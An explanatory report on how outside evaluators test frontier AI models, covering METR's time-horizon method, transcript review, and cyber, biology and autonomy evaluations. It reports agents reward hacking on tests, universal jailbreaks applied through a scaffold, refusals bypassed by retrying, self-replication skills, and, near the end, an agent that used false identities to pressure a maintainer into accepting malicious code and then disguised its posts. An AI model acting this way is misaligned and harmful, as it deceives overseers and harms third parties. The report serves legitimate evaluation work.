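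AISI published the playbook because every team attempting serious evaluation had been building this infrastructure from scratch, and few had documented it. The playbook includes code for some parts and only explanations for others. It describes AISI's system as it stood in June. AISI has since had to tighten its security, after some of its agents took sustained action against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. In October AISI described the changes it had made and the work that remained.

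### How METR and Apollo came to use it

METR used to run its tests on its own platform, Vivaria. A researcher could start a task, run an agent on it and follow every request to the model in a web browser, adding comments at important points. Much of the platform was for elicitation, in which the researcher would spot a problem in a run, change the agent and try again. The tasks followed METR's published format, the METR Task Standard. Vivaria is still available, but METR's *Vivaria* page says that METR is moving to Inspect and recommends it for new projects.

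Changing software can make new results hard to compare with earlier ones, because the same model may score differently on the new system. When METR moved its main measurements to Inspect and added new tasks, it announced the change and retested models under the new set-up. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites this as an example of good practice. METR has since built its own open-source platform on top of Inspect to run large tests in the cloud, and it also contributes code to Inspect.

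Apollo Research also had its own software, on which it had run tens of thousands of samples. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* (November 2024) explains why the organization hesitated to switch. Apollo's program was simpler and fitted its work exactly. With Inspect, it would have less say in the design and might wait longer for new features. Converting its old tests could take weeks and would introduce new bugs. But Apollo had found it painful to convert its tests for partners who used different software, and Inspect's developers were working on features, such as secure sandboxes, that Apollo would have needed months to build.

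Apollo now builds all its new tests on Inspect, which it chose after a three-month trial. Inspect's developers often answered complicated questions within minutes or hours, and they added many features the morning after Apollo asked for them.

Relying on someone else's software is risky, but open-source code reduces the risk because an evaluator can keep running its own copy if the maintainers stop work. An evaluator can't do this with a service that runs on a company's servers. OpenAI's Evals platform, for example, was due to shut down on 30 November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*.

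AISI, METR and Apollo all use Inspect, so a bug in it could distort their results in the same way. Agreement between them is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if each had written its own software.

### Why evaluators read the transcripts

A pass rate shows how often an agent failed, but not why. AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* looked for the reasons in the 6,390 hacking runs. One agent refused to do the task in 10% of its attempts. Another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30% of attempts. Several gave up easily on hard puzzles, and in about 30% of their messages they said they did not have enough information to solve the task. AISI had told the agents to use a tool on every turn, but two of them did so less than half the time. All of these behaviors lower a score without showing that the model lacks the skill, and a better scaffold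 or a helpful-only model might remove some of them.

Scores are too high when agents cheat by using a shortcut in the test instead of doing the work, which is usually called reward hacking. METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of transcripts, includes 103 in which agents did this without being prompted to and 32 in which they gave up with plenty of resources left. METR searched for these cases, so the counts are not estimates of how common they are. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

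METR initially estimated from its tests that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a skilled person roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after people reviewed the runs and METR stopped counting successes that came from reward hacking.

Suppose the evaluator corrects the repair test's score after reading all 20 transcripts. In two of the 15 successes, the agent found an old, working copy of the program in the project's saved history and restored it. One of the five failures was unavoidable because the evaluator had left out a file that the program needed. Removing that sample leaves 19. If the two restored copies count as failures, the agent scores 13 out of 19, or 68%. If the evaluator drops them as well, because the agent might have repaired the program without the old copy, it scores 13 out of 17, or 76%. Both choices are defensible, so readers need to know which one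 the evaluator made.

Test runs produce too much text for people to read by hand. According to Transluce's *Introducing Docent*, 100 tasks with ten runs each produce millions of tokens. Docent uses language models to summarise, group and search transcripts, and it can load Inspect's logs directly. When a user enters a question such as "where is it reward hacking?", Docent searches the transcripts, prompts the user to clarify anything ambiguous and writes a precise definition of the behaviour to search for. Inspect has a similar companion tool, Inspect Scout. CAISI, the US centre, has also built AI tools to find and fix cheating in its tests, which it describes in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

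These tools can miss cheating or flag it where there was none, so an evaluator still needs to check some of the results by hand. METR's collection could help, since it also contains transcripts that METR has confirmed as harmless, which a good tool should not flag. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) addresses the same problem by presenting a way to structure an analysis so that other people can verify it.

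### What OpenAI asks of a test set-up

OpenAI published a playbook in May 2026 to advise outside evaluators on designing and reporting tests. It argues that an agent's score reflects the whole set-up, including what it calls the harness, which consists of the scaffold, tools, memory and rules for retrying. OpenAI therefore recommends that evaluators decide what they are trying to show before they choose a scaffold.

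To show what a model can do, an evaluator should use the strongest scaffold, tools and budget that a capable user could reasonably have. To compare models, the evaluator should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same, and use either one scaffold or a fixed set chosen in advance. These aims can conflict. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did better in long hacking exercises when its scaffold used compaction, which keeps the important information when the record of a run grows too long. A standard scaffold without compaction might be fair for comparing models, but it would understate what GPT-5.5 can do.

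An evaluator testing safeguards should attack them as strongly as the attackers it has in mind would. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards, it found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. It then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a scaffold that applied the jailbreak repeatedly during a long task. Testers who only typed in prompts might have overestimated the safeguards.

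OpenAI wants the report to describe the model's settings, tools and safeguards, and the budget in tokens, time, money and number of attempts. If the score was still rising at the largest budget, the report should call it a lower bound. When an agent can try repeatedly, OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost per success. An attack that works only 5% of the time, at $10 an attempt, costs an average of $200 per success, which many criminals could afford.

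The playbook then lists problems evaluators should check for every time they run a test: reward hacking, refusals, broken tasks, sandbagging and contamination. Contamination means the model saw the answers in training or can look them up during the test. The report should explain how the evaluator looked for each problem and how any confirmed cases changed the score.

OpenAI has a stake in how people test its models, but most of this advice would make tests harder on those models, because a stronger scaffold and a larger budget tend to reveal more dangerous ability. The exception is a warning that a safeguard test with too large a budget can exaggerate the danger.

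The advice about Codex is more open to question. OpenAI asks evaluators to include at least one run with Codex when they test its models, which is reasonable, since many customers will use the models that way. It also suggests Codex's command-line version as a standard scaffold for comparing coding agents from different companies. The code is open, but a scaffold that OpenAI builds may suit OpenAI's models best. The playbook also leaves out propensity evaluations, which make up much of Apollo's work. OpenAI says more work is needed to understand how the scaffold affects them.

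### What evaluators keep private

Evaluators publish much of their software but keep many test problems secret, such as AISI's 71 hacking puzzles. Secrecy guards against contamination, which is why OpenAI's playbook recommends private or newly written tasks.

Some tests would also be dangerous to publish. AISI released the part of its container-escape test that uses well-known types of weakness, but withheld other problems for security and to keep the test valid.

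Transcripts are also sensitive because they may contain working attacks or confidential details of an unreleased model. When AISI published its analysis of the hacking runs, it called the two developers "A" and "B", even though the models were already public.

As a result, outsiders can inspect the software but often cannot repeat the test. Another evaluator can repeat it if the first shares the problems in confidence, and repeating it is much easier when both already use Inspect.

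## How does METR turn test results into a time horizon?

METR condenses about a thousand test runs into one figure, the time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length means the time a skilled person needs for the task. If a model's 50% horizon is two hours, METR expects it to succeed about half the time at tasks that take such a person two hours. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure because models were reaching the top of individual benchmarks faster and faster, and there was no good way to put a weak model from 2019 and a strong one from 2025 on the same scale.

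The time horizon measures how hard a task is, and has little to do with how long an agent can keep running. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they can do, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, partly because they often write a program in one go. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't make a thousand-hour task, since a thousand people could each solve one. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new problem.

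### The tasks and the people who time them

The original suite had 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 of them, which take people between one minute and 30 hours. In one nine-minute task, the agent has to find and fix an error in the input files for a molecular simulation. In a 56-minute task, it has to work out from example files how to convert data from one format to another, and write a program to do it.

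RE-Bench added seven machine-learning research problems, each rated at eight hours. METR also wrote 66 very short tasks that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script (a file of commands). It included these for the oldest models, which fail at almost anything longer.

To measure how long the tasks take people, METR paid professionals with an average of about five years' experience to do them as quickly as they could. The professionals generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 of these attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. A task's rating is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. The ordinary average would be two hours and 20 minutes, because the longest time raises it more.

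Only 286 of the professionals' 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks succeeded, and METR leaves the failures out of the ratings. A task that most people fail can therefore get a fairly short rating, based on the few who completed it. For another 21 HCAST tasks, METR relied on its researchers' estimates.

### Fitting the curve

Before the main test, METR adjusts the scaffold on a small set of development tasks. It then runs the agent six times on each task in a larger, separate set (the 2025 study used eight runs). METR counts each run as a pass or a fail. If a task gives a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which for RE-Bench is the average score that people reached in seven to nine hours. Reviewers then check the runs for cheating. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

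Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and METR describes the fall with a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and runs from nearly 1 down to nearly 0:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the horizon, and *b* is the slope, which controls how steeply success falls. METR already has *t* for every task and a pass or fail for every run, so it finds the values of *h* and *b* that best fit those results. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is one half whatever the slope, which is why *h* is the 50% horizon.

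Because of the logarithms, every doubling of task length counts as an equal step in difficulty, whether from five minutes to ten or from five hours to ten.

Suppose a model has a horizon of 120 minutes and a slope of 0.6. The formula gives it a 65% chance on a one-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task. To find its 80% horizon, set *p* to 0.8 and rearrange:

log₂ *h* − log₂ *t* = ln(0.8 / 0.2) / 0.6 = 1.386 / 0.6 ≈ 2.31

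The 80% horizon is therefore 2.31 halvings below 120 minutes, or about 24 minutes. This gap is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks near the horizon, and a model's chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's estimated horizon was two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

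### How uncertain the estimate is

Many tasks come in families of similar problems, and a large family could dominate the result. METR therefore weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. In a family of nine, each task has a weight of one third, so the whole family counts as three tasks.

METR calculates the margin of error with a bootstrap, which imitates repeating the study by resampling the existing data. It draws task families at random, sometimes the same one more than once, then draws tasks from those families and runs from those tasks. It fits a new curve to these runs to calculate a new time horizon. METR repeats this process 10,000 times, and the range containing the middle 95% of the horizons is the confidence interval.

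These intervals are wide because tasks that take people the same time vary a lot in difficulty for models. But an unusually easy set of tasks would raise every model's horizon together, so Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the trend than in any one model's estimate. The intervals don't account for the possibility that the curve has the wrong shape or that the tasks are unlike real work.

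### The trend since 2019

In the 2025 study, the horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Over the whole period it doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240), so it more than tripled each year. METR also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, but both fitted the data much worse than an exponential.

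Kwa and colleagues extended the long-run trend to a time horizon of 167 hours, a month of human working time. Their central estimate was that models would reach it in mid-2029. Models improved faster in 2024 and 2025, and extending the trend from those years alone gave a date of 2027 or even late 2026, but that trend was based on only seven models.

METR released the second version of the measure, *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), in January. Of its 228 tasks, 31 take people eight hours or more, up from 14. However, METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. The table shows some of the new results.

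| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |

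Since 2023, the horizon had doubled every 131 days on the new version, compared with 165 days on the old one. At the new rate it grows about sevenfold a year. The new tasks lowered the estimates for old models and raised those for recent ones, which made the trend line steeper. One version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and admits it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The measured speed of progress therefore depends partly on which tasks METR added.

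The move from Vivaria to Inspect had a smaller effect. On the same tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria, probably because its scaffold suited them.

### When a model completes nearly every task

To find the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the model fails. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take people 16 hours, and a model passes eight out of ten of them. With a slope of 0.6, the formula gives a horizon of about 79 hours. If the model passes nine out of ten, the horizon rises to about 200 hours. One extra success adds more than 120 hours, and both estimates are far longer than any task the model attempted.

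METR's suite reached this stage within weeks of being enlarged. In a progress report that February, METR (2026) described version 1.1 as nearly saturated. Lee (2026) reported in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, released the same month, ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

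Small decisions in the analysis also matter more for models whose horizons are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks. In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme curves. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of older models. The January estimates for the newest models in the table are therefore probably a little high.

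Cheating had a much bigger effect on the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) detected more cheating from this model than from any other public model it had tested on its standard scaffold. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to find out what the secret tests contained. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Dropping the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those runs as successes gave more than 270 hours.

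METR didn't consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Relying on the developer's scores made this conclusion less independent than a successful measurement would have been.

In its 2026 reports on Anthropic's models, METR looked for other evidence. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit to the model's ability quickly. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set a limit. But Mythos 5 sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research problem it made poor choices about what to measure. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting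 several weeks.

In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on only five tasks over ten working days to find out whether it would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. One task was a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Another tested how well the model judges conceptual arguments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) put the model's research ability at or slightly above that of Claude Mythos 5.1 and said the model was still far from replacing Anthropic's researchers. It described the external findings as consistent with this.

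METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, largely because the model did well on the speedrun, and also because of what Anthropic told METR. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely. It reached these views in September, before it finished a separate assessment with much more access to Anthropic's internal information.

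On 20 November 2026 METR published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, along with more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

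### How well the horizon reflects real work

The suite consists mostly of software tasks, so, as METR acknowledges, a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can do half of all two-hour office tasks. In a follow-up study, METR found that horizons in other fields grew at similar exponential rates but differed widely in length. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

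A time horizon also depends on who was timed. METR timed professionals who were new to each task, as a new employee or freelancer would be. Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. At those ratios, a task that takes a contractor two hours would take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times predicted, but less often than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore advises people to read a horizon as the time a newcomer would need.

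A computer can score every task in the original suite, which is rarely true of real work. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, works best on tasks like these, so progress on them could be faster than progress elsewhere. To check, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on the less messy ones, but improved at a similar rate on both. This is some evidence that the trend carries over to messier work, but even METR's messiest tasks were scored automatically.

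METR also tried the method on SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. The horizon doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own suite. Part of the difference probably comes from the benchmark's time estimates, which were too low for the easiest problems. Both trends were exponential, but the doubling time clearly depends on the benchmark as well as the models.

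Statisticians have also questioned the logistic curve. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time is an equal step in difficulty. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, though elsewhere it rises roughly as METR assumes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through this range in the two years between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so METR's chart probably exaggerates how much they improved in that time. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates also predicted results better on data they had held back.

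The choice of curve matters even more for high success rates. If an agent had the same chance of going wrong for each minute a task takes a human, its success rate would fall exponentially with task length. A 50% horizon of two hours would then mean an 80% horizon of 39 minutes, instead of the 24 minutes in the logistic example. Someone who needs reliable work would do better to test the agent on tasks like their own than to rely on either curve.

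### The trial with experienced developers

METR has also tested directly whether AI makes programmers faster. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked for years on large open-source projects. The developers supplied 246 real jobs from those projects, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours on average. For each job, the researchers randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

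The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they thought it had cut it by 20%.

The trial and the time horizon measure different things, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have a horizon of about an hour at the time and still not help these developers. They knew their code very well, which makes people much faster, as METR found when it compared contractors with maintainers. The trial also counted the time they spent writing prompts, waiting and correcting the AI's work, whereas a horizon test only records whether an agent passes on its own.

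Code can pass a project's automated tests and still need work before the project can use it. METR later gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from open-source projects. Its code passed the projects' tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use as is, because of problems such as missing documentation or poor code quality.

The 19% slowdown applies to early-2025 tools and to a small group of experts working on code they knew well. METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. With AI, developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time, and new recruits took an estimated 4% less. The intervals around both estimates included no effect, running from 38% less time to 9% more for returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for new recruits.

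METR considered the new data unreliable and thought it probably understated the benefit of AI. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, so the trial lost many of the tasks where AI would have helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who took part, and it struggled to time developers who ran several agents at once. It thought AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it could not say how much, and it began to redesign the experiment.

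## What have outside tests of dangerous capabilities found?

By 2025 the best models were beating specialists on many of the biology questions that outside evaluators had written, and in 2026 they began to complete simulated attacks on company networks from start to finish. It is much less clear how much they help an untrained person do dangerous work in a real laboratory. The broadest evidence is in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which Britain's AISI published in December 2025 after testing more than 30 models.

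### How to test a dangerous ability without causing harm

Evaluators mostly test skills close to the dangerous ones. SecureBio's virology test, for example, covers laboratory methods that have both legitimate and harmful uses, and leaves out overtly hazardous material. A high score means that a model has some of the knowledge an attacker would need, but not that anyone could use the model to carry out a whole attack.

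Evaluators test hacking on targets they build themselves. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to exploit a weakness in a practice system to find a "flag", a short piece of hidden text that a computer can easily check. A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the agent has to carry out a long series of steps.

How isolated these targets are depends on the evaluator. In July 2026 AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times with the developers' misuse filters off. It left internet access on so that agents could download tools. In ten of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI found no resulting harm, and it stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the problem. It now plans to monitor tests as they run and to allow internet access only when there is a good reason.

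A model's score means little without a human score to compare it with. People with PhDs or equivalent experience average 38% on AISI's biology questions, so a model that scores 50% does better than the average specialist.

A model that answers well may still be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask, so uplift studies test how much AI helps people do a task. AISI commissioned RAND, a research organisation, to run a randomised uplift study of how much AI helps less skilled hackers. In RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, 157 people attempted security challenges between September 2025 and January 2026.

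### Hacking

AISI sorts its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need. In late 2023, models succeeded less than 9% of the time on apprentice-level tasks, which require one to three years' experience. Two years later, the best models succeeded half the time, according to AISI. In 2025, it also tested the first model that could complete an expert-level task, which usually requires more than ten years' experience.

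AISI has also applied METR's time-horizon method to these tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that the horizon for hacking was doubling every eight months, or nearly tripling each year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which means the horizon grows nearly sixfold each year.

Two models then beat even the faster trend. Only six of AISI's tasks take experts eight hours or more. Under AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

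Other groups have found similar rates. AISI calculates that METR's software results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, ran a hacking study with ten security professionals and estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI and Lyptus both borrowed METR's method, so any faults in it would affect all these estimates, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent.

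In April 2026 AISI assessed Mythos Preview in more depth. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI then tested it on "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from scouting the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

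GPT-5.5 finished the same range in two of ten attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). Ten attempts each are too few to rank the two models, because the 95% intervals overlap (11% to 60% for Mythos Preview and 6% to 51% for GPT-5.5). AISI later reported GPT-5.5's result as three out of ten. By then it had also tested a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the range in six of ten attempts and became the first model to complete AISI's second range. An evaluation of one checkpoint can therefore understate what the same model will do a few weeks later.

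The ranges are easier than many real targets because they have no active defenders and the agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. On the other hand, the model's performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with more money might get further.

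Anthropic considered Mythos Preview so dangerous that it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, and sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). AISI's results support both Anthropic's claim of a large step forward and the sceptics' point that GPT-5.5 was about as capable. AISI's tasks are private, so its scores are not directly comparable with Anthropic's.

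### Chinese models

In late 2024 the British and American institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. These evaluations required the developers' cooperation. In July 2026 the institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot, whose agreement they did not need. According to AISI, they found Kimi K3 less capable at hacking than the leading closed American models.

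AISI tested two open-weight Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, without using the developers' own services. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that on 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months before its release. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. Through most of 2025, AISI had found open-weight models trailing by six to ten months.

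This gap gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can download models with the same abilities and no effective safeguards. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by trying again. The open models were also cheaper. A long run on the range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 for the older Claude models used for comparison.

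AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. It also warns that these models may not match the more recent jump by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly.

### Biology and chemistry

AISI has written more than 280 open-ended questions each for biology and chemistry, on topics such as designing experiments and laboratory technique. Specialists average 38% on the biology questions. Models first beat that score in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to 60% higher than the specialists, or about 61%. In chemistry, specialists average 48%, and models' scores were rising quickly. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the best models scored almost 90% higher than specialists.

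The Virology Capabilities Test focuses on this kind of troubleshooting. SecureBio published it with the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that exam-style questions miss much of laboratory work, such as interpreting an ambiguous result and deciding what to do next. Scientists often learn this from colleagues instead of textbooks. The test has 322 questions, some with images.

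Virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on test questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025 and beat 94% of the virologists. SecureBio reported that an unreleased version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Both GPT models beat every specialist who had taken the test, though many of the specialists answered only some of the questions.

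Refusals make some of SecureBio's other scores hard to interpret. Claude Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on a test of general laboratory methods but scored higher than GPT-5.5 on the ones it answered. SecureBio left the refused questions out of the score, and the remaining questions may be easier than the full set. Counting refusals as wrong answers would understate the model's capabilities. Testing a helpful-only version avoids this problem. On one sensitive agent task, the launch version of GPT-5.6 Sol refused, while the helpful-only version set a new record.

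Some newer tests have agents build things. *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from AISI and SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could recreate specialised AI tools for biology. Some developers keep these tools closed to prevent misuse, but that offers little protection if an agent can rebuild one from a published description. The researchers gave each agent the tool's training data and either the full scientific paper or only its abstract. The agent had 12 hours with one graphics processor, in a sandbox without internet access.

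All four agents matched the simplest of the three tools on the chosen measure. On a more complex protein-design tool, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% of the original's score with the full paper and 101% with only the abstract. Its version isn't necessarily better overall, because the agent was working to raise that one score. No agent clearly reproduced the most complex tool. GPT-5.6 Sol appeared to match it, but had submitted a lookup table of known protein structures instead of training a model.

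The average attempt cost between $13 and $31, which would deter few people. But the agents may have memorized some of the published code during their own training, and they were given the tool's training data. A closed tool whose developer keeps its data private would probably be harder to copy.

### Do models help novices in the laboratory?

Models clearly help non-experts write laboratory instructions. In an AISI test, those with a model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible set as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the model group would have.

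The effect was much smaller in a real laboratory. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had 153 people with little laboratory experience work alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. About half could use the leading models of mid-2025, with the safety classifiers off, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

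So few people finished that the trial could have missed a real benefit. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is plausible, and a very large one is unlikely. Models often gave wrong answers when participants asked which materials to order, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

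AISI reports more positive results from its own internal studies, in which novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. It also reports that novices who used the model more were more likely to succeed, but this could be because determined people both use the model more and work harder. Hong and colleagues found no clear link between heavy use and success on the one task they analysed.

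Some of the results seem to conflict because they measure different things. METR (2026), in an article by one of the people who ran the trial, notes that o3's success against virologists left open whether a novice could use AI to do laboratory work. The trial resolved that question for mid-2025 models. Newer models score higher on the written tests, but only another trial could show how much more they help novices in the laboratory.

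### Getting past the safeguards

A dangerous ability matters less if the public version of a model refuses to use it. But AISI has found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it has tested. They have become harder to find for some models. AISI's experts needed ten minutes to get past one model's protections against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

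Some models still refuse dangerous requests much more reliably than others. When SecureBio tested the released version of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests. The best systems refuse more than 90%. GPT-5.6 Sol also answered 99% of the harmless requests, so its safeguards rarely blocked legitimate users.

### Acting without supervision

AISI tests autonomy partly with software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. Models almost never completed these in late 2023, but by mid-2025 the best succeeded more than 40% of the time.

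Another set of tests, RepliBench, covers skills that a model would need to copy itself across the internet. In one test the model has to pass a financial service's identity checks, and in another it has to buy computing power. On 11 of these tests, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at getting money and computing power than at installing copies of themselves and keeping them running. The tests are simplified, and AISI thought that models were unlikely to complete the whole process in real conditions.

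The July 2026 incident provided some unplanned evidence from the real internet. An agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code.

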